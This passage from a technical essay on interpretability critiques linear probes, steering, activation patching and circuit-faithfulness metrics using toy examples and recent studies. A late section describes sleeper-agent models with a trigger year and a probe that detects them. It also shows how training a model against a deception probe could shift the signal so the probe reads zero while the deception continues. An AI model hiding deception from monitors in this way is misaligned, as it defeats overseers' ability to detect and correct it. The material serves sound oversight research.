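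The formula only tallies outcomes, so d counts failures that happened by chance as well as those the critic caused. An agent that solves a task half the time will often succeed on one run and fail on the next, even without a critic. This makes it easy to misread d as the share of good runs that the critic turned into failures. The net change is safer to interpret because, if the critic had no effect, chance gains and losses would cancel out on average.

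The harm has two possible explanations. The critic may have learned to recognise hard tasks, and so interrupted many runs that were going well. Its AUROC pools runs from only 21 test tasks, and Vasudev and colleagues don't report a within-task score. Or the interruption itself may have disrupted the agent, as they believe. They estimate that even perfect failure prediction would have gained only 4 to 8 points. The large differences between agents fit their explanation but don't rule out the first, since the critic's AUROC was also lowest for MiniMax-M2.1 (0.897). Interrupting some runs at random moments could separate the two explanations. If random interruptions did as much damage as the critic's, better prediction would not solve the problem.

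### What remains after the task is fixed

If a predictor has a high within-task AUROC on repeated runs by one model, differences in task difficulty or model ability can't explain its score. It must be detecting something that differs between successful and failed runs, but that feature may correlate with failure without causing it. For example, an agent might sometimes open the wrong file early on, causing both a string of error messages and a failed run. The error messages would predict failure within the task, but hiding them from the agent would not fix the run.

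Random sampling allows a causal conclusion about the first word at which runs differ. Until that point, the model has received and written exactly the same text, so chance alone decides which word comes next. If, over enough runs, those that continue with one word succeed more often than those that continue with another, the choice of word caused the difference. Anything later in a run depends on what came before, so the same comparison can't isolate its effect. To test a later step, a researcher has to copy a run up to that point, change one thing and let many copies continue.

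Even then, as with the ten additions, the mechanism would still be unknown. In the two problems where Bulut's model failed with unusually short answers, a probe that predicts those failures from the fourth token may be detecting the state that leads the model to answer at once, or another state that occurs alongside it. Comparing more runs can't show which, because both states would be present in the same runs.

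## Testing activation probes by intervening on the model

An experimenter can separate two internal states that always occur together by changing one and leaving the other alone. Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because anyone who has a network's weights can pause it at any layer (one of the successive stages of its computation), overwrite some activations, and let the remaining layers run as before.

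Probes need this test because, like other learned predictors, they may rely on correlated drivers.

### Training a probe

A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of activations:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Each h is an activation at one layer, often for the last word of a text, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. To build a truth probe, researchers run the network on statements they know to be true or false, save the activations, and adjust the weights until true statements score high and false ones low. The weights also define the direction in the space of possible activations along which the score rises fastest.

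If the probe works on new statements, the activations contain information about truth that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers call such information decodable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, explains why the network may still not use it. Later layers may ignore the information, for instance because it is left over from an earlier step. The probe may also rely on something else that correlates with truth, as word frequency correlates with part of speech.

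A flexible probe can do well by memorising its training examples, while relying little on what the network has computed. The survey credits John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) with a test for this, the control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy and arbitrary labels with 92% has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorising words could explain most of its success.

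But control tasks don't detect whether a probe relies on something correlated with the property it is meant to predict, such as word frequency. The control task's arbitrary labels are unrelated to frequency, so a probe that relied on it would do badly on that task and get a high selectivity. Selectivity also doesn't measure what later layers do with the information. Low probe accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

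### A large weight on a unit with no signal

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B. A carries a signal s, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus random noise n with a standard deviation of 3. B carries the same noise and nothing else:

A = s + n

B = n

A alone predicts truth poorly, with an AUROC of 0.68, and B alone is at chance. But A − B = s, so a probe with weights of 1 and −1 makes no mistakes. B gets as much weight as A because subtracting it cancels the noise in A. An analyst who took large weights as a sign of where the network represents truth would wrongly include B.

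Neuroscientists have the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates to decide where to remove tissue. Classifier weights don't show this, but multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives a pattern that shows where the signal appears. Suppose a classifier gives input A a weight of 1 and input B a weight of −1. If A has a variance of 10, B has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 9, the pattern is 10 − 9 = 1 for A and 9 − 9 = 0 for B, so the signal appears only in A.

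This pattern points in the same direction as the difference between the class averages. A averages 2 higher for true statements than for false ones, and B averages the same for both.

The weights and the pattern don't show how the rest of the network uses the two units. Suppose an experimenter pushes the activations a distance of 1, either along the probe's weights (A up by 0.71, B down by 0.71) or along the class difference (A up by 1). The table shows how much each push would change the quantity that later layers use.

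| Quantity that later layers use | Push along the probe's weights | Push along the class difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 1 |
| A − B | 1.41 | 1 |

Both networks have identical activations in this layer, so they would yield the same probe with the same accuracy, and distinguishing the networks requires an intervention.

### Amnesic probing

Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to find out whether a network uses what a probe decodes. They removed the information from the activations and checked whether the network's performance suffered. For a probe with weights w, one round of removal is

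h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which subtracts the part of h that lies along w, so that the probe gives every case the same score.

One round of removal may not erase the signal. In the example, h·w = s and ‖w‖² = 2, so the subtraction changes both A and B to n + s/2. This makes the original probe useless, but a new one trained on either unit would have an AUROC of 0.59, and a network that used A would still receive half the signal. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeatedly fitted a new probe and removed its direction. Removing the class difference instead would set A to zero and leave B as pure noise, erasing the signal in one round.

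Barez and colleagues treat a drop in performance after the removal as evidence that the network used the information. This inference holds only if the procedure removed nothing else important. Repeated removal makes this harder to guarantee, because each round deletes another direction that may carry other information.

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in predicting a property need not match how much a task depends on that property. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) build on that result by asking more specifically which parts of an accurate probe correspond to things the model uses.

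### A truth probe on Gemma-2-9B

Single activations are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in representing many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. There are many more features than activations, but a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero on any one input. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe features that Anthropic extracted from one of its models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for errors in code. They point out that feature labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature, not from its effect on the model's behaviour.

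Tiwari and colleagues used an existing sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and had it respond "True" or "False". A truth probe on the same layer separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then ranked the features by probe alignment and by output sensitivity. Probe alignment is the size of w·d, which is how much the probe's score changes per unit of the feature. Output sensitivity is the average size of the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Chance would give 0.6, so the rankings are related, but 88 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive.

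The researchers ablated features by subtracting their contributions f·d from the activations, then let the model finish. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing sets of equal size that ranked high only for probe alignment changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's score, changing it by 24% compared with 5% for the shared features. Likewise, changing B in the two-unit example would change the probe's score but not the model's answer if later layers used only A.

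The gap between shared and probe-only features is smaller on new data. When the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, ablating shared features changed 12.2% of answers and ablating probe-only features changed 8.5%.

A further comparison also complicates the paper's title. It uses averages over five samples of statements, with 16 features in every set.

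| What the researchers removed | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features to which the output was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

Removing the whole direction had a substantial effect, so this probe did pick up something that the model used. The size of the weights was misleading because alignment ignores how strongly a feature is active, and a heavily weighted feature that is almost always zero contributes almost nothing. The features in the second row came from a procedure that accounted for both weight and activity, and removing them had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction. The same distinction between sensitivity and contribution mattered in the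 sea temperature benchmark.

It is less clear what the shared features represent. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True". But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800, so there were few "False" answers to change. The ablation changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation did not make the model more honest. The features might carry a general inclination to answer "True" instead of an assessment of the statement.

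The researchers left out another type of probe, a logistic regression, because its weights were too unstable. When they varied a penalty on large weights, which takes one line of the training code, its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% but its 30 most important features changed. This is another example of the Rashomon effect. At the strongest penalty, the overlap with the unpenalised probe's list (shared features divided by all features on either list) was 7%.

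The study is a preprint that mainly tests one probe on one layer of one model. The sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations with an error of about 21% by the paper's normalised measure, and ablating its features can't test the parts of the activations that the autoencoder leaves out.

### Reading a concept and steering with it

Steering adds something to the activations instead of removing it. The experimenter picks a direction, adds a multiple of it while the model runs, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Developers often use a probe's weights as the direction. In the two-unit example, if later layers use only A, these weights steer the model less effectively than the class difference does.

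Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two on three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They studied truthfulness, using questions with true and false answers, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. For each concept they built a range of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the direction corrects for noise. For units A and B, the formula gives weights of 1 and −9/(9 + λ). When λ is close to 0, the weights are close to those of the perfect probe, 1 and −1. As λ grows, the weight on B shrinks towards zero and the direction approaches the class difference.

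A stronger push usually has a stronger effect, so the researchers compared directions at push strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the class difference than the best direction for probing was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the class difference. But for truthfulness, pushing along the best probe moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as pushing along the class difference did.

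The result for sentiment was milder. The best probe steered about as well as the class difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. Much of that gain came from using different texts for probing and steering. With matched texts, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The order of the two best directions was more consistent, holding in 59 of 60 combinations when the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. They calculated all the directions by formula, so the result may not apply exactly to probes trained in the usual way.

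Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when during training a readable direction begins to affect the output. The study used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many points in training. It covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points each, on four kinds of task. After 1,000 training steps, probes already had AUROCs of at least 0.99, but the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores were near chance (0.52). Those scores reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

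Steering along the probe's weights had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, the effect was no larger than steering by the same amount in random directions might produce. Four of the five exceptions were in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was in the right direction, in the largest model at step 8,000, but the effect was gone by step 16,000. About two exceptions would be expected by chance at the threshold used.

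The paper's data don't show representations becoming causal at all, although its subtitle says they become readable before they become causal. The null result is also weak for the largest models. The biggest effect in the study was 0.016 on the answer score, but a random push typically had an effect of 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the largest, so an effect of 0.016 in those models would have been indistinguishable from noise. Sadeghi and Becker also found that a good probe can be a poor steering direction for a concept that other directions do steer. Xun tested only the probe's weights, so the models may have used the same information along a direction that the study never pushed.

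### What can go wrong with an intervention

Redundancy can make a real cause look irrelevant. Suppose units C and D both carry a signal, and the next layer responds if either is active. Ablating just one changes nothing because the other still triggers the response. The network's dependence on them shows up only when both are ablated. LOCO gives each of two identical features a score of zero for the same reason. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance after amnesic probing does not show that the network ignored the information.

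Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction in each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B that separates Chinese text from English. Pushing along it at layer 18 of 24 turned almost all of the model's English output into Chinese (a ratio of 0.994), whereas random pushes of equal size produced a ratio of 0.027. This is strong evidence that a decodable direction can control behaviour. Pushes towards English in the middle layers also worked on Chinese prompts. Removing the direction in the early and middle layers left the Chinese output at its normal ratio of 0.89, but removing it at the last layer cut the ratio to 0.18. Later layers may have recovered the language from the prompt, or from other directions that the ablation left intact. Ablating only a middle layer would therefore have wrongly suggested that the direction didn't matter.

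Removing features together can also hide their causal effects when those effects oppose each other. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more and more shared features, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126 because removing the last 30 pushed the answers the other way.

The opposite mistake is to break the network and treat the damage as evidence of a cause. Suppose a unit has a value close to 50 for every input. It carries almost no information, but later layers may depend on that constant, so setting the unit to 0 could garble everything the model writes. Shuffling a column creates the same problem for permutation importance. Setting the unit to its average value is usually safer, and Srivastav did the equivalent for the language direction, but combinations of average values can still be unusual.

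Tiwari and colleagues checked for damage by confirming that every answer was still "True" or "False". This rules out gibberish, but a damaged model could also give a well-formed wrong answer. Their comparison with random features is a better check, since removing those should also cause any general damage. But removing the random sets probably took away much less activity than removing the others, because most features are inactive on most inputs. The comparison with the 16 features most aligned with the probe is more convincing. Those features accounted for 13.9% of the size of the activations, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, so removing them disturbed the model more, but it changed fewer answers.

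Steering needs controls of this kind because some answers change under almost any push, and without controls an analyst would credit those changes to the direction being tested. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying "I don't know". Among questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, this raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points in Llama and 30 in Qwen. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7 and 9 points.

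Successful steering shows that pushing activations along a direction can alter the output, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that a push may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that normally plays no part in the behaviour. Steering can also be unreliable. Ronge and colleagues reproduced Anthropic's basic steering results on Llama 3.1 but found that success depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the push and the context.

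### When a probe only has to raise an alarm

A probe can give reliable warning of a behaviour without detecting its cause. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger (in one case, the year 2024) appears in the prompt. The researchers took the activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", and subtracted those for the same question followed by "no". The resulting direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC of over 99%, although the question mentioned neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

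The survey reports the explanation that triggered and normal inputs produced widely separated groups of activations, which many directions could separate. If so, the high AUROC is not evidence that this particular direction had anything to do with the behaviour. A monitor that only has to flag triggered inputs doesn't need that evidence.

Testing a probe by intervening on the model matters more when someone wants to know what went wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 they got from features of the text. But no single probe they tested found the step at which the reasoning became unrecoverable more accurately than a rule based only on length.

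An alarm that relies on correlates can also stop working when conditions change. Suppose that on a new kind of text, the noise in unit B still has a standard deviation of 3 but is no longer the same as the noise in unit A. Subtracting B now adds noise instead of cancelling it, and the AUROC of the previously perfect probe falls from 1 to 0.63. This is worse than using A alone, which still gives an AUROC of 0.68. Accuracy on the original texts did not indicate that this reversal would happen, but ablating B beforehand would have shown that the probe relied on a unit that the behaviour did not depend on.

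Probes trained on real models face this risk in several forms. Tiwari and colleagues cite work in which highly accurate probes relied on the format of the task, so a change of format could make them fail. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe trained at one point in a model's training also gets worse when researchers apply it to a copy from another point. Some of this loss is avoidable. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of entirely different models on neutral text, then used it to move probes between them. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over chance. But someone has to know that the model has changed and refit the map.

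Training a model against its own probe is a harder case, because it rewards the model for making the probe fail. Suppose s now marks deception, the model's deceptive behaviour depends on unit A, and a developer penalises the model whenever the probe's score, A − B, is high. Training could lower the score by reducing the signal in A, which would also reduce the deception. But it could equally lower the score by adding a copy of the signal to B. A − B would then always be 0, so the probe would never detect the deception, which would continue because A hasn't changed.

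A probe on A alone would block that escape, so it helps to know which unit the behaviour depends on. But training could still move the signal to a unit that the probe doesn't cover. Barez and colleagues report that even in ordinary training, the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. A developer who trains against a probe would therefore have to repeat the interventions on the new model before trusting that a low score means less deception.

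## Circuits as mechanistic models, and how they are tested

Interventions on a probe test one direction, or one set of features, at one layer. They don't show how the network computed the information there or how later layers use it to produce an answer. A circuit is a hypothesis that a particular subset of the network's components and connections carries out one behaviour, from input to output. It could serve the same purpose for a language model as a hydrologist's equations do for a river.

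Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from one word's position to another, and an MLP block, a small neural network that transforms the information at each position. Every head and block reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and blocks as nodes and a connection wherever one component's output can reach another.

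The best-known circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in a small version of GPT-2, performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

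### How a circuit could check an attribution

Suppose an assessor predicts when GPT-2 will give the wrong name, and its most important feature is the distance between the two mentions of John. Under the circuit model, distance should matter if it stops the early heads from detecting the repetition.

To test this, a researcher would lengthen the gap in otherwise identical sentences and see whether errors increase. If they don't, distance was only correlated with the errors. If they do, the researcher would run the long sentences again but replace the early heads' outputs with those from the short ones. If the errors disappear, the circuit accounts for the effect and the attribution is right. If the errors remain, distance causes them through some other mechanism and the circuit is incomplete.

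A circuit could also cast doubt on an attribution before any experiment. Suppose the assessor relied on the kind of gift. The circuit has no path from "drink" or "book" to the choice of name, so swapping the gifts should leave the error rate unchanged.

No published study seems to carry out this whole comparison, from an assessor's attribution to a circuit and back, although the literature is large enough that one may exist. Some studies do part of it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, started from the mechanism. They predicted whether a model's answer would be correct by checking whether the variables that drive its behaviour had taken the expected form, or by reading those variables' values. On unfamiliar data, these predictors did better than predictors whose features had no established causal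 role. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) started from the attribution. It computed Shapley values for probes that read sparse autoencoder features, then checked the scores against the effects of ablating and steering those features, but not against a circuit.

A more basic obstacle is that existing circuits mostly account for a model's correct answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that hand-built circuits, and those from most automated methods, reproduced these answers much better than the model's particular wrong ones. A circuit that leaves out the source of the errors can't serve as a reference explanation for checking a predictor of those errors. In one case study on IOI, extending the circuit allowed it to reproduce some of the mistakes it had missed.

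### Activation patching

Giving the early heads their outputs from another sentence is an example of activation patching. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model. A clean run processes the original prompt, a corrupt run processes a version without the relevant signal, and a third run repeats one of them with a single component's activation taken from the other. The measured effect is

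Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Here a is the component's activation, δ is the difference between its values in the two runs, and M is a score computed from the output. For IOI, M is often the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

Noising puts a corrupt value into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupt run to test whether the component is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the output depends on two components a and b, both equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupt run.

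| Starting values | Change | y = max(a, b) | y = min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 1 | Set a to 0 | Stays at 1 | Falls to 0 |
| a = b = 1 | Set b to 0 | Stays at 1 | Falls to 0 |
| a = b = 1 | Set both to 0 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |
| a = b = 0 | Set a to 1 | Rises to 1 | Stays at 0 |
| a = b = 0 | Set b to 1 | Rises to 1 | Stays at 0 |

When the output is the maximum of two components, noising one at a time gives both a score of zero, even though the output depends only on them. Denoising finds both. When the output is the minimum, noising finds both and denoising finds neither. Using both methods would therefore find the components in either case, but larger backup groups require testing combinations, and 1,000 components already make almost 500,000 pairs.

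Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 that do little in normal use but take over when researchers ablate the heads that copy the name.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every combination of neurons within small groups. He used questions that take two steps to answer, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question he picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the first step, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer, which is Simba in this example. He repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among questions where replacing all 12 switched the preference, he found two subsets with no neuron in common that could each switch it alone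 in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

This resembles the maximum, but the neurons were probably not backups for one another, because their effects nearly added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 1. If the preference starts at 2.5, any three neurons are enough to bring it below zero, so many separate sets exist. If it starts at 8.5, nine are needed, and any two sets of nine share at least six neurons. Yavuz's data fit this explanation. Separate sets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the initial preference was below 4, and for 4 of the 13 on which it was higher, though he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

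### Path patching

Activation patching changes what every later component receives. Path patching changes what one component receives from one other. The input to a receiver r is the sum of the outputs oᵤ of all earlier components u, so a researcher can replace the single term that comes from a sender s:

xᵣ = Σ oᵤ

xᵣ′ = xᵣ − oₛ + oₛ′

The receiver then runs on xᵣ′, while other components still get the original output of s directly.

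Path patching can reveal effects that cancel each other out. Suppose a component s feeds two others, r = 2s and t = −2s, and the output is r + t. Changing s from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 0, so activation patching gives s a score of zero. Path patching gives −2 for the connection from s to r and +2 for the connection from s to t.

### Attribution patching and its second-order correction

Patching needs a separate run for each component, which is manageable for heads and blocks but much harder for neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks in the models they studied, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

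Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient ∇M, which a single backward pass through the network provides for every component:

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. It fails in the redundant case. If a = 1 and b = 0.99, the slope of max(a, b) with respect to a is 1, so the estimated effect of setting a to 0 is −1. The true effect is −0.01, because the maximum falls only to b.

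Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for curvature:

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. It would be enormous for a real network, but the formula uses only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass to compute. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Curvature at the patched neuron itself was almost unrelated to the error, which explains why earlier corrections based only on that curvature were inadequate.

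The extra term can also make an estimate worse. Let M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), which rises steeply and then levels off, and let a go from 0 to 3. The true change is 0.95. The gradient alone gives 3, and the correction makes it 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which is further from the true value and has the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang address this by splitting the patch into several steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each one, which gives 0.88 here with five steps.

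The average error was measured on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The factual tasks in the table require a model to recall a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
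| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Pythia-410M behaves like the example that levels off. The results on factual recall are less encouraging than the paper's summary suggests, since errors of 32% to 64% remained in all five models even with five steps. Researchers studying this task would still have to patch the important components directly.

The correction also needs a separate calculation for each component, which loses much of the speed. Zhang and Wang therefore apply it only where the curvature term is large relative to the first estimate. One head that detects repeated words in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Their check flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. But the check would miss the error for the maximum, because its graph consists of straight pieces, so the curvature at a = 1 is zero and the estimate looks reliable.

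### Testing a whole hypothesis

A list of important components doesn't explain what they compute. Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, tests a hypothesis about that computation by matching parts of the network to variables in a simpler causal model.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first calculates a + b and stores the result at a particular location. To test this with an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds a + b, it now holds 9, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds only a, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output measures how well the hypothesis fits.

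The same method works for redundant components. Under the hypothesis y = max(a, b), setting one component to 0 leaves y unchanged, while setting both to 0 lowers it. Setting a to 0 is enough to rule out the rival hypothesis y = a, because y would then fall, and it doesn't.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations that it predicts can be exchanged without affecting performance. For inputs (a, b, c), if the location depends only on a + b, its activations on (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with those on (0, 3, 8), since 1 + 2 and 0 + 3 both equal 3. The researcher makes every swap that the hypothesis permits, throughout the network, and measures how much performance drops. A large drop means that the network was using a difference that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. But a hypothesis can pass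 because it permits too few swaps. If it holds that the location depends on every detail of the input, activations can be swapped only with those from an identical input, which changes nothing.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms as standards for mechanistic explanations. It groups Chan and colleagues' work with causal abstraction. In both approaches, researchers propose a causal model of the network and check it with activation patching or a similar method.

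### Benchmarks with known mechanisms

InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024), provides small transformers trained so that specified components carry out a known program. Like the artificial climate data whose true contributions were known, these models let researchers check a method against a known answer. If the method fails to find the right components, the method is at fault.

Even here, the answer depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench tasks in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. For one task, the program's graph corresponded to 30 connections, but they had to keep 587 to reproduce the benchmark's own way of running the circuit, because the benchmark preserves all outputs of the chosen components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that preserving all these outputs can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85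 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that a discovery method selected.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on two tasks, finding circuits and finding where a network represents a given causal variable. Its results support using attribution methods to find circuits, but cast doubt on sparse autoencoders as a way to isolate variables whose causal role is already known.

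### Faithfulness, and how it can favour the worse circuit

For pretrained models nobody has the answer key, so researchers judge circuits by faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the whole network's output when they replace everything outside it. Geng and colleagues calculate it as

F(S) = −average KL(p_M ‖ p_S)

Here p_M is the network's probability distribution over possible outputs, p_S is the circuit's, and KL measures how much they differ, with 0 meaning they are identical. The replacements can be activations from another prompt (resampling), averages over many prompts, or zeros.

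During this test, the components inside the circuit keep running but receive altered inputs, an effect Geng and colleagues call context distortion. For instance, a circuit that leaves out a constant signal can look perfectly faithful if the researcher replaces that signal with its average, but useless if they replace it with 0.

Yavuz found signals of this kind in a model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model's preference therefore depended on the signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about the particular question.

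To test whether context distortion leads to wrong choices of circuit, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They counted a pair as misranked if one circuit had higher faithfulness but the other matched the full network's answers, including its wrong ones, more often on new prompts. For one task, completing a year with a later one, they counted valid answers instead. The circuits came from four discovery methods applied to four tasks in pretrained models. EAP applies attribution patching to connections, EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points, ACDC removes connections one by one, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep.

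| Method | Misranked with resampling | Average gap in agreement | Misranked with zeros | Average gap in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The headline range of 13.2% to 24.4% comes from resampling, and the accompanying gaps are small. Agreement was measured on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a gap of one point is three answers out of 300. Some of these misrankings probably result from chance differences between the prompts used for scoring and those used for testing. Chance is less likely to explain the results with zeros. Among circuits that the researchers made by editing the known circuit for completing years, faithfulness misranked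 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues then tested the explanation on 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked. Each pair had a gap of at least half a point and was misranked on both sets of prompts, which makes chance a less likely cause. Without changing the circuits, the researchers restored some of the outside signals from the intact network. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

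This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the problem, but the figure of 96 depends on a generous search of up to 50 random sets of signals per pair. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would be a useful control. If it reversed those just as often, the rankings would be fragile in general. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may also supply information that a circuit could not compute itself. Their test of which circuit is better also uses resampling, so it measures behaviour in an altered context, and a circuit could score better on both measures without being the mechanism.

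### When several circuits fit

Even a perfect measure of faithfulness might not pick out one circuit. A mechanism is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. The Rashomon effect can also occur within a single network. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation of some very small networks and found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

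Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2, with a penalty for reusing connections the search had already chosen. Two of the circuits they found for IOI had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about twice as many as expected by chance. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

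Chen and colleagues' data don't quite support their conclusion that both mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation. When they removed the smaller circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance for a choice between two names, although 1,193 of the other circuit's connections were still in place. That circuit therefore works in isolation but not as a backup within the rest of the network. A search over about 32,000 connections may find combinations that solve the task when everything else is set to zero, whether or not the intact model solves it that way. The same study found a circuit with only three connections, which may reflect how easy the test is to pass more than how GPT-2 works.

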